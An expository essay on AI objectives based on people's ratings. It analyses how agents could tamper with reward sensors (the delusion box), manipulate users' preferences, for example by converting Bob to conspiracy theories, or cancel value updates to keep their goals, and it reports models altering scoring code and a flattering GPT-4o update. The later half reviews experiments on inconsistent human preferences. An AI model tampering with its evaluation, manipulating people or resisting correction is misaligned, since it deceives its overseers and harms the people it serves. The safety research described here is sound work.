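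Every person adds a positive amount to the sum in the brackets, and the minus sign turns that amount into a loss. Creating someone therefore always lowers the score, however much power they have, and removing someone from the list raises it. An AI with this objective needs a rule about births and deaths just as much as one that averages ratings.

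## Formal models of agents that tamper with sensors or people

An AI that maximises an average rating can raise it by improving people's lives or by interfering with how it gets the ratings. Sensor tampering changes what the AI observes, as when a burglar holds a photograph of an empty corridor in front of a security camera. Tampering with people changes the raters so that they are content with less. Both count as wireheading, but they need different remedies, because an AI that has tampered with people can still have accurate observations.

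### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied sensor tampering by giving a theoretical agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the agent and the world and can replace any observation with another. The agent decides how to set it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe its effect on rewards as

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

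where *ř* is the reward that someone meant to give, *r* is the reward the agent receives, and *d*ₛ is whatever the box does when the world is in state *s*. If the box is off, the two rewards are the same.

Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins 60% of its games and loses the rest. It can expect 0.2 per game by playing honestly. If it sets the box to always show a reward of 1, it can expect 1 per game, whatever happens on the board. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise the reward it receives, will therefore use the box once it is clever enough to discover that it can. An AI that maximised the ratings arriving through its microphones would have the same reason to play itself recordings of contented people.

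### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard answers that the agent's utility should depend on the state of the world, as described by the model it has learned, and not on its observations. The agent can't see that state directly, so it averages over the states that fit its record:

$$u(h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h')\, u_0(h', z')$$

where *h*′ is a record of actions and observations, *z*′ is a possible history of the world that fits it, and *u*₀ is the utility of the two together. Observations now matter only as evidence. An agent that switches on the delusion box loses that evidence, and the loss makes it worse at getting what it is meant to get.

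In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent that keeps observing scores 0.875 and one that blinds itself scores 0.5. The same numbers arise with a lamp that each minute has a 7/8 chance of staying as it is and a 1/8 chance of switching. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the lamp's next state. If it can see the lamp, it guesses that nothing will change and is right 87.5% of the time. If it blinds itself, it knows only the last state it saw. Its first guess is still right 87.5% of the time, but its second is right 78% of the time, its tenth 53%, and later guesses are barely better than chance.

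| What the agent maximises | Box off | Box on |
|---|---|---|
| The reading on a display that shows 1 after a correct guess | 0.875 | 1 |
| Correct guesses, judged by its model of the world | 0.875 | 0.5 in the long run |

The agent's record has to include its own actions. Hibbard explains that an agent whose utility did not depend on them could not account for having blinded itself, and would treat the box's output as information about the lamp.

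He also notes that the argument works only if the environment stays partly random. If the lamp switched exactly every minute, the agent could look once and know its state from then on, so it would score 1 with the box on or off. A small saving in electricity could then be enough to make it stop looking. Human societies are so hard to predict that this exception probably matters little for an AI that serves them.

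A more general problem is that sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter point out that a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still give its highest value to states in which the display shows 1. An agent with that function would use the box. They prove that an agent has no reason to use the box if its utility depends only on the rest of the world, and only a slight reason if the state of the sensors can change its utility only by a small amount. Hibbard told them privately that his functions differ in spirit from the ones they analyse, but they think much the same argument applies to both. If an AI asks modelled people to rate futures, its utility should depend almost entirely on the rest of the world, because hardly anyone cares what the AI's sensors show.

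### Evidence that the agent can forge

The AI also has to learn what people want from evidence that it can tamper with. Everitt and Hutter study this problem with an agent that uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, a method they call value reinforcement learning.

In one example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns a 2/3 probability to its owner rating a loss at −1, and a 1/3 probability to the owner rating it at +1, perhaps because the opponent is a child. The owner rates a neutral position at 0 either way. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should choose the neutral position.

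But the agent could also lose and fix its reward sensor at 1. It would then have to conclude that its owner enjoys seeing it lose. It would value the loss at 1, so this plan looks better than the neutral position. The agent still judges the result by what it believes its owner wants, but its tampering has made that belief false. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further restrictions, such an agent gives every action the same expected value as an ordinary reward maximiser, so learning values offers no protection by itself.

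Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if, in every state *s* that the action might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every possible reward *r*. *B* is the agent's prediction of the reward it will actually receive. *C* is the reward it should expect given its present beliefs about what the owner wants. After an honest loss, both give a 1/3 chance of 1 and a 2/3 chance of −1. If the agent fixes the sensor, *B* gives a reward of 1 for certain while *C* still gives it a chance of 1/3, so the rule forbids the action.

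The rule works because it stops the agent from planning what it will come to believe. Averaged over the rewards it might receive, its later belief in each utility function must equal its present belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Opening the door can tell you whether there is any milk, but the decision to open it can't. Someone who opens the door while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes has fixed the answer in advance. For permitted actions, the agent's value function simplifies to

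$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

which contains no reward at all. The agent judges each state by what it now thinks its owner wants, and still learns from the honest rewards it receives.

A small simulation tested this with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent formed its starting beliefs about ten candidate utility functions from two states known to be honest, and in most configurations the rule left it only honest states to choose from.

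This shows that the method can work when someone can vouch that a few observations haven't been tampered with. The theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward. Removing the incentive to tamper also doesn't stop an agent from damaging its sensors by accident, or someone else from tampering with them. In a neutral position, for instance, the rule allows the agent to reverse its sensor, because a reward of 0 stays 0. A candidate utility function that simply values a high reading is another problem, because it fits every reward the agent receives and no evidence can rule it out.

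The agent might also persuade its owner to enjoy seeing it lose, and the reward of 1 would then reflect what the owner actually liked. The model can't represent this because it treats the owner's utility function as fixed. The rule might still block the persuasion, since the agent could predict that it would lead to a reward that its present beliefs make unlikely. But if the owner's tastes were going to change anyway, every action could fail the test for the same reason, leaving the agent no permitted action.

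### People who are easy to please

In 2001 Hibbard proposed that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later wrote that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. He illustrates this with an AI that gets rewards by helping a man, then operates on the man's brain so that the rewards continue whether it helps or not. Defining utility over a model of the world does not prevent this, because the man's contentment after the operation is a fact about the world that an accurate model will include.

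*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of cases where an AI's actions can change a person's preferences. Standard models of decision-making have states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world, and each θ has its own reward function. To compare two plans, the designer has to decide which θ's reward function to use at each moment.

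Their main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob is not a conspiracy theorist and never wants to see them. If he saw them he would become one, and would then want to see them all the time. Bob's reward is −100 the first time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory and 100 each time after that. If we count doing nothing as 0 and rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, ten days look like this:

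| Who rates each day | Average if the AI never shows them | Average if it shows them daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on that day | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 0.5 | 0 |

An AI that asks Bob for a rating each day will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses 0.5 on the first day but gains 0.5 on each of the other nine. The ceiling on ratings doesn't prevent this, because the conversion is worthwhile even if Bob then gives only an ordinary top rating.

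A longer horizon strengthens the incentive. With Hibbard's discount factor at 0.99 and no end date, Bob's later gains are worth 99 times the loss on the first day. An AI that counted only the first day would leave him alone, but Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence people, so it is only a partial remedy. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already have an objective of this kind, because they add up clicks or other engagement from each user as that user is at the time.

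The average bounded utility objective relies on models of individuals, which would make such influence easier. An AI that can predict how Bob will answer a question about his life can presumably also predict what would change his answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows a person's biases and vulnerabilities can pick the arguments and framings most likely to overcome that person's resistance. Such a system might also gradually shift the person's preferences toward its own ends, which the paper calls "preference laundering".

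### What present-self rating removes

If the AI uses Bob's ratings from the start, showing him conspiracy theories every day scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 0.5. Present-self rating works because the rater is fixed before the AI acts, so the AI can't raise the score by making Bob easier to please later.

This removes one reason to influence people, but others remain. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets around to it, though his AI could motivate him, and he would hate the life if he did. An AI that follows his present wishes has a reason to push him into poetry, and it would not stop when he became miserable. By his own ratings at the time, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

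The AI may also protect values that a person would otherwise outgrow. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI first learns his preferences, its best policy under present-self rating is to keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues also consider Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot trained on what he wanted at first. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even though he would eventually have questioned them.

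*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a related argument about whole populations. A system can treat values as fixed either by adopting one set as a permanent target or by tying each user to the preferences it currently infers. If it keeps people close to their old preferences while their circumstances change, those preferences suit them less and less.

Lock-in isn't inevitable, though. People can give high ratings to a future in which their grandchildren think for themselves, and an AI that serves those people has a reason to leave the grandchildren free. How strong that reason is depends on how much people today value open-mindedness. Many people value it in general but make exceptions for their most cherished beliefs, which are the ones lock-in would preserve.

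An AI could also game the present self's ratings. In Hibbard's design, the model of a person tours a future before rating it, and the tour could change the model's views. A tour of a world full of conspiracy theories might convert Bob, for example. An AI that searches a huge number of futures for the highest rating could settle on one that is unusually good at winning over visitors. Shorter tours would leave less time for persuasion, but visitors would also understand less of what they were judging.

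### Relearning people's values

Hibbard tries to prevent lock-in by having the AI relearn people's values regularly. Suppose it does this every January, and in December it is planning the next year. If it judges next year by the ratings of next year's people, it has a reason to make them easier to please. If it uses today's ratings instead, it can foresee that the January update will make it serve different values, with results that rate worse by today's standards. It then has a reason to cancel the update or to stop people from changing their minds.

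Hibbard proves that, under ideal conditions, an agent will not choose to change its own objective. If it already picks the best action at every step, a modified version of itself can't do better by its present standards. This helps keep the agent's goals stable, but it is also why Hibbard has to write updates to the objective into the agent's definition. Even then, he admits that an agent whose updates conflict with its current goal may act to remove them. Everitt and Hutter describe the same danger for a learning agent whose objective changes at each step. In the extreme case, it would modify itself so that it could no longer learn.

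One way to avoid the conflict is to have the agent plan as if its present objective would last forever, even though it won't. Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna analyse such agents in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). These agents have no reason to protect their objectives, because their plans ignore the possibility of change. But they will plan badly. For example, an agent might spend the year laying foundations for a stadium, then abandon them when its objective changes in January.

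Hibbard's own solution lets values evolve but penalises actions that make people easier to please. After an action, the agent takes the events that followed and compares two ratings of them, one by people as they were just before the action and one by people as they are at some later time *n*. In simplified notation,

$$\delta_n = \text{rating by people at time } n \;-\; \text{rating by people before the action}$$

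Since the events are the same in both ratings, Hibbard attributes any increase to a change in people's values. He offers three possible tests. The strictest requires that δₙ never be positive. The second requires only that its average not be positive. The third uses a weighted sum in which later values count more. An action that fails the chosen test gets a value of 0, and the agent learns from its past actions which kinds of action to avoid. With invented numbers for three years, the tests give these results:

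| Action | δ in years 1, 2 and 3 | Strict | Average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music lessons that people come to love | 0, +0.05, +0.10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A fad that soon bores people | +0.10, −0.05, −0.10 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A campaign that unsettles people, then wins them over | −0.10, −0.05, +0.10 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Advertising that leaves people dissatisfied | −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

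All three tests reject the music lessons and accept the advertising, because they check only whether people have become easier to please. Someone who learns to enjoy music may have a good reason to rate the same year higher. Hibbard expects advanced AI to give people better education, and hopes this will strengthen their concern for the common good. If education also makes people appreciate their lives more, his filter would classify that education as tampering.

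The tests also don't reliably show whether an action caused a change in ratings. If a religious revival makes people more contented, ratings will rise after every action the AI took just before it, including repairing a bridge. The comparison doesn't show what people would have been like if the AI had acted differently.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that missing comparison. It proposes "bounded influence", a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to what would have happened under a baseline policy, which in some settings could be minimal intervention. Suppose a viewer now picks a long film over a series of short clips 60% of the time. With minimal intervention, this would fall to 50% in a year, but a recommender system that promotes short, exciting videos would bring it down to 20%. The system would be responsible for 30 of the 40 percentage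 points of that drop. A limit of 10 points a year would rule out the system's plan without penalising it for changes that would have happened anyway.

This is more sensible than Hibbard's filter when the baseline is clear, but choosing the baseline involves a value judgement. For example, a child left mostly alone may never learn to read. A yearly limit also allows a large change over ten years if each year's comparison starts from the preferences the system has already shaped. A limit on size alone does not distinguish curing a phobia from causing one. *Constructive Alignment* focuses especially on rapid changes that leave people worse off, but someone still has to decide which version of the person is the better judge of that.

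### Can the present self judge a changed one?

Dolores's proposal gives this job to the present self, who can veto a future self as somebody else. One difficulty is that the veto protects whichever self the AI meets first. Before his conversion, Bob would reject the conspiracy theorist he might become, but afterwards he might reject the man he used to be.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best by the standards of every version of the person that the AI could bring about. Different plans can seem right in two stories with the same ratings. Suppose Bob is a boy who hates reading lessons on the first day and loves them from the second day on. Most parents would want the lessons to continue, but his table of ratings would be the same, so the AI could not tell from the ratings alone which version of Bob to trust.

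People don't always want an AI to follow their present wishes, either. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The earlier Alice wanted authority over the later one, but we may still think that an adult should be able to change her mind about what she eats. An AI that maximised her future satisfaction could also soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly.

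Asking a chain of selves doesn't solve the problem. If each self only has to accept the next, the AI could lead Bob into conspiracy theories through a hundred small steps, each of which he would accept. If every past self has a veto, as in a later version of Dolores's rule, then ten-year-old Bob can block a career that would bore him. Someone would have to decide how far back the rule goes and which changes matter, and people disagree about both.

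Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define a good outcome when preferences change, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal choice in many situations. The eight don't exhaust the possibilities, so the comparison doesn't rule out a better definition. Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive answer, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

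### Cheating by current systems

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has reported that some frontier models cheat on its tasks, for example by altering the code that scores their work. This resembles sensor tampering, since the models raise their scores without doing the work the scores are meant to measure, but it doesn't show what they would do if their objective were people's ratings. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, which is closer to tampering with people.

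### What the proofs assume

Hibbard's proof that an agent will keep its objective assumes that it has enough computing power to find the best action exactly, and that the rest of the world can affect it only through its observations. He acknowledges that a real AI would have to approximate, and that it would run on hardware that other people and machines could alter. His more realistic agent learns to estimate the value of its actions from experience, but he has no proof that it will stay true to its designers' intentions. He expects, at best, that its estimates will probably be approximately right.

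Even if he leaves direct changes to the agent's program off its list of possible actions, the agent could still build a second machine that changes the program. There are too many such indirect routes to list, so the agent must have no motive to take them, which is what the proof was supposed to guarantee. He suggests that designers instead estimate the probability that an agent will depart from their intentions, and look for ways to reduce it.

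The agent's record can also be altered. Orseau and Ring showed in 2012 that an agent whose memory is stored in the world cannot always tell whether something has changed that memory. Hibbard suggests keeping a small amount of secure memory with codes that reveal changes to the rest. These codes can reveal that someone edited an old conversation with Bob, but not that someone put pressure on Bob before the conversation.

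The argument for present-self rating assumes an accurate model of each person. An AI can't change who Bob was yesterday, but its model of him can be wrong. If the model slightly overestimates how much Bob likes flattery, the search for the highest rating will favour futures that exploit the error. Basing the model on Bob at a fixed date preserves this error along with his values. The argument also assumes that Bob has a settled rating for the model to predict.

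## Experiments and surveys on people's own valuations

Psychologists can check whether someone has a settled valuation of something by asking for it in two ways. For example, someone should put a higher price on the bet they prefer, but in many experiments people don't.

### Prices and choices

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and, separately, to name a price for each. One pair looked like this:

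| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

People who chose the safe bet often put the higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

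Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, here $16, and adjusting it downward for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the big prize matters less. Lichtenstein and Slovic add that this mismatch between prices and choices could be expensive, though one need not call it irrational. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If they acted on all three judgements, they could buy the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet and sell that for $3.50, which would leave them with no bet and $1.50 less than they started with.

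The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear in 1979, partly by letting people play for real money. The effect persisted despite all their changes to the method, as Collins and James (2015) recount. When participants playing for money chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher more than half the time. In 1996, James Cox and Grether found that reversals became rarer after people had taken part in repeated auctions. Practice seems to reduce reversals, but people can't practise choosing between whole futures.

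Rating a future from 0 to 1 is more like naming a price than making a choice. Someone who rates a future on its own may start from its most striking feature, such as a cure for cancer, and give too little weight to the rest. The same person might choose a duller future over it if they saw the two side by side. The average bounded utility objective is calculated from numbers, so it would use the person's rating rather than their choice.

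People can also fail to notice that they didn't get what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the swapped-photograph study that Hibbard cites. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of faces and, for three of the pairs, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. Participants noticed only about one in eight swaps at the time. This may only show that they had no strong preference between two strangers' faces. But if people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, an AI can't rely on a modelled person's reasons to check that person's ratings.

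### Preferences that run in a circle

If someone prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*, no utility function fits, because each option would need a higher number than the next all the way round. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such circles with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
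| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize, but between *a* and *e* by the chance of winning. He screened 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight who seemed to do this. Over five weeks, each of them made every choice 20 times.

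One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but *a* over *e* only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had circular preferences, and for five of them a statistical test rejected the explanation that their preferences were consistent but their choices were somewhat random. When Tversky explained the idea of consistent preferences to the students, they were almost certain that theirs were consistent.

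The experiment shows that circles can occur but not how common they are, because he selected these students for the pattern. The choice of options also matters. Of 36 other students, 13 passed his screening test with the gambles above, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps between the odds. An AI that compares many slightly different futures might therefore find more circles than one that compares a few very different ones.

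In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Among the 15 students who passed a similar screening, choices formed a circle in 31% of the sets of three applicants. Tversky would expect 20% from consistent people who sometimes choose at random. One student, after hearing the rule that produces such circles, called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

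Tversky also proved that circular preferences can arise under other rules in which people compare options feature by feature and add up the advantages. If the options can differ in three or more features, circular preferences can be ruled out only if every difference counts in proportion to its size on the person's own scale. People who give small differences less than proportional weight will have circular preferences among some options.

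Ratings can't form a circle, because numbers always have an order. They therefore look more consistent than choices, but they hide any circularity in those choices. Any ratings Tversky's student gave the five gambles would contradict at least one of the student's usual choices, and an AI that asked only for ratings would not detect the contradiction.

*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders Tversky's data on students and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argues that there is still no unambiguous evidence of circular preferences. *Testing Transitivity* describes how a person's choices can look circular when their preferences are consistent at every moment but change between choices. Suppose someone's mood gives them one of three rankings, each a third of the time: X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; or Z, X, Y. They will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two-thirds of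 the time, as Ann, Ben and Cara did when they voted.

Tversky's student may have been like this. The student's five proportions around the circle from *a* to *e* and back add up to 4.10. No mixture of consistent rankings can produce a total above 4, because each ranking can agree with at most four of the five preferences in the circle. But with only 20 choices per pair, an excess of 0.10 could easily be chance.

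Ranyard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early replications supported Tversky but that more recent research had cast doubt on the evidence. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found stronger evidence with lotteries they designed to produce circles. The idea behind their design is easy to see with three invented lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

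| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| A | $2, $4 or $9 |
| B | $1, $6 or $8 |
| C | $3, $5 or $7 |

Lotteries A, B and C each pay $5 on average. A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B pays more than C with probability 5/9, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. Anyone who picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. For some of Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, a cycle like this was the most common pattern, even after they allowed for some randomness in the choices of people with consistent preferences.

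Changing preferences are nearly as hard for an AI to handle as circular ones. Suppose the person with three moods rates their first choice 1, their second 0.5 and their third 0. Hibbard's method averages over the answers a model might give, so X, Y and Z each get 0.5. The person then has no influence on the decision, even though they care a great deal about it at every moment.

### What averaging can remove

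The averaging that Hibbard relies on to filter out people's inconsistencies removes independent errors but not a bias that everyone shares. Errors can also be partly shared. If σ is each person's typical error, *n* is the number of people, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then

$$\text{typical error of the average} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With σ = 0.2 and 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 raises the error from 0.002 to 0.02. Asking eight billion people instead would hardly reduce the error.

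Even an error of 0.02 can matter, because an AI that searches for the highest average will tend to pick futures whose averages are overestimated. Suppose it compares a million equally good futures, and the errors in their averages follow a bell curve and are independent across futures. The winner's average will usually be about 0.01 too high if the typical error is 0.002, and about 0.1 too high if it is 0.02.

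Good evidence indicates that people depart from expected utility in many of the same ways. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected such departures and explained them with prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses separately and don't weigh probabilities in proportion to their size. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the original experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker.

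In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. But when both chances are divided by four, most prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 4,000 has utility 1, the first choice implies that 3,000 has a utility above 0.8. The second implies that a quarter of that utility is below 0.2, so the utility must be below 0.8. Asking more people won't resolve this contradiction if most of them make both choices.

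A shared bias affects a decision only if it favours some futures over others. If everyone rates every future 0.1 too high, the ranking stays the same. But the biases in these experiments favour particular options, such as long shots when people name prices and guaranteed gains when they choose.

The limits of the scale can also turn random errors into a bias. Suppose people would rate a future 0.95 after careful thought, but their first impressions are equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Half of them answer 0.75. The other half would answer 1.15, but the scale stops at 1, so they answer 1. The average is 0.875, and asking more people doesn't remove the bias. Random errors therefore lower the average ratings of the best futures and raise those of the worst.

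### Separating wants from mistakes

To correct people's errors instead of averaging them out, an AI would have to infer from their behaviour both what they want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine either.

They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. Together these produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

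$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even an AI that knows a person's policy π perfectly still has to decide which planner *p* and reward function *R* produced it, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

A game for young children shows the difficulty. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test in which a child points at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and gets the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Their behaviour fits several explanations:

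| What the child wants | How the child turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| More treats | Can't resist pointing at them |
| To do exactly what the child does | Perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | Acts this way whatever the goal |
| To avoid everything the child does | Always picks the worst action |
| Fewer treats | The first row's planner in reverse |

Watching the child in other situations doesn't rule any of these out, because each explanation can cover everything the child would ever do.

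The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the whole policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The second, third and fourth rows add only a few lines to the policy, such as "whatever the child does gets a reward of 1, and everything else gets 0", so they are among the simplest explanations possible. The last row differs from the first by two minus signs, one on the wants and one on the planner, so it is about as simple as the first.

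The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how people go wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would need many facts like this. Suppose a person's policy takes a million bits to describe, the silly explanations add 100 bits, and the sensible one 50,000. Hibbard's observing agent divides a program's score by four for every extra bit, so the sensible explanation would have practically no chance.

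The theorem requires a programming language in which the simple constructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a plausible conjecture. Considering a program's running time as well as its length does not help.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and think, judging by his confidence, that he will. The two goals are opposites, but either could lead her to call.

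We could tell whether Alice wants money or Bob by looking at how she decides. If she calculates the odds from the cards, she wants money, and if she studies Bob's manner, she wants Bob. But if Alice is human, we would need to know which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. A neural network that only learns to predict her answers, as Dolores imagined, might not follow the same steps as her brain.

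Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will let an AI infer the rest. For the three-year-olds, it might be enough to assume that children want the tray that makes them happier when they get it.

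It is less clear that a few assumptions are enough for adults. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and the order of questions affected how people described their own values. The AI's builders may therefore have to choose between competing assumptions, though this variation doesn't rule out shared ones.

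The average bounded utility objective already makes such an assumption, that the number a person gives measures what the person wants, and this lets the AI sidestep the theorem. But giving a number is also behaviour, and the children's pointing shows that people can understand a question and still give an answer that doesn't match what they want.

### One utility function for one inconsistent person

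Armstrong has also worked on a procedure for turning one person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function. It starts from "partial preferences", which are mental comparisons between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The procedure extends these comparisons to whole worlds and takes a weighted sum. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to care less about status, change the weights. If a woman wants to marry a man only because she thinks it will make her happy and respected, the procedure counts happiness and respect but not the marriage itself. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences.

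*toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains how Armstrong's earlier method of adding up comparisons could give two worlds the same utility even though the person had directly ranked one above the other. Suppose Priya prefers teaching to nursing, nursing to office work, and nursing to driving a bus. Each comparison gives the winner ½, the loser −½, and any other job 0. Teaching wins once and scores ½. Nursing wins twice and loses once, so it also scores ½. If she had also preferred nursing to one more job, nursing would come first, so the result depends on which comparisons she happens to have made.

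In the LessWrong discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one participant defends this kind of approximation by arguing that nobody can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway, so replacing them with a utility function loses little. Another possibility discussed there is to treat one inconsistent person as a group of consistent ones and add up their utilities, as one would for a society under Harsanyi's theorem. Comparing utilities within one person would then raise all the same problems as comparing them between people.

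A participant replied that he loves his children and likes chocolate, but at any given moment he is much more likely to be annoyed with his children than tired of chocolate. An AI that took consistency as a sign of importance would rank chocolate above his children. He wanted a theory of how people go wrong that would explain why this is a mistake, but he didn't know how to write one that would work in general.

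Some conflicts may not be mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that utility functions cannot represent values that have no common measure. Someone may be unable to rank a career as a musician against one as a doctor, and might still be unable to if the doctor's salary were slightly higher. If the two careers were exactly equal in value to that person, the higher salary should make them prefer being a doctor. A rating scale would force the person to give both careers a number, and the AI would treat any difference between the numbers as a preference.

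### What a number on a scale means

Even a perfectly consistent person has to decide how to use the scale. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, a management-science experiment, tested whether people properly adjust the weights they give to an option's features when the range of possible outcomes changes. Each weight should reflect how much difference the feature makes between its worst and best cases, so a wider range needs a larger weight. Participants did increase their weights, but not by enough, under both methods tested.

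Suppose Nadia is choosing a flat and would pay £100 a month to save 10 minutes of commuting. The commutes differ by up to 40 minutes. If rents differ by up to £200, worth 20 minutes to her, rent should have a third of the total weight. If they differ by up to £800, worth 80 minutes, it should have two-thirds. If Nadia raises the weight only to a half, £800 counts for as much as 40 minutes, so her weights imply that £100 is worth only 5 minutes to her, even though she still values it at 10.

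Ratings from 0 to 1 may have a similar problem, because they too depend on the worst and best outcomes a person has in mind. If the AI adds a horrific future to the list, people should rate the ordinary futures closer together. The experiment suggests they might not adjust their ratings enough, although it tested weights on features rather than ratings of whole futures.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection to happiness surveys in 2019, in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. These surveys often let people answer "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", which puts the answers in order but doesn't fix the distances between them. Suppose everyone in one town answers "pretty happy", while in another town half answer "very happy" and half "not too happy". If the answers score 1, 2 and 3, both towns average 2. With scores of 1, 2 and 4, the second town has the higher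 average, and with scores of 1, 3 and 4, the first does. Bond and Lang showed that stretching the scale like this can reverse well-known findings about which groups are happier.

A scale from 0 to 1 has finer steps, but the step from 0.2 to 0.3 may not be as large as the step from 0.6 to 0.7. Questions about gambles could determine the size of each step for one person, as they did for Ann's present job, but different people may still use the same numbers differently.

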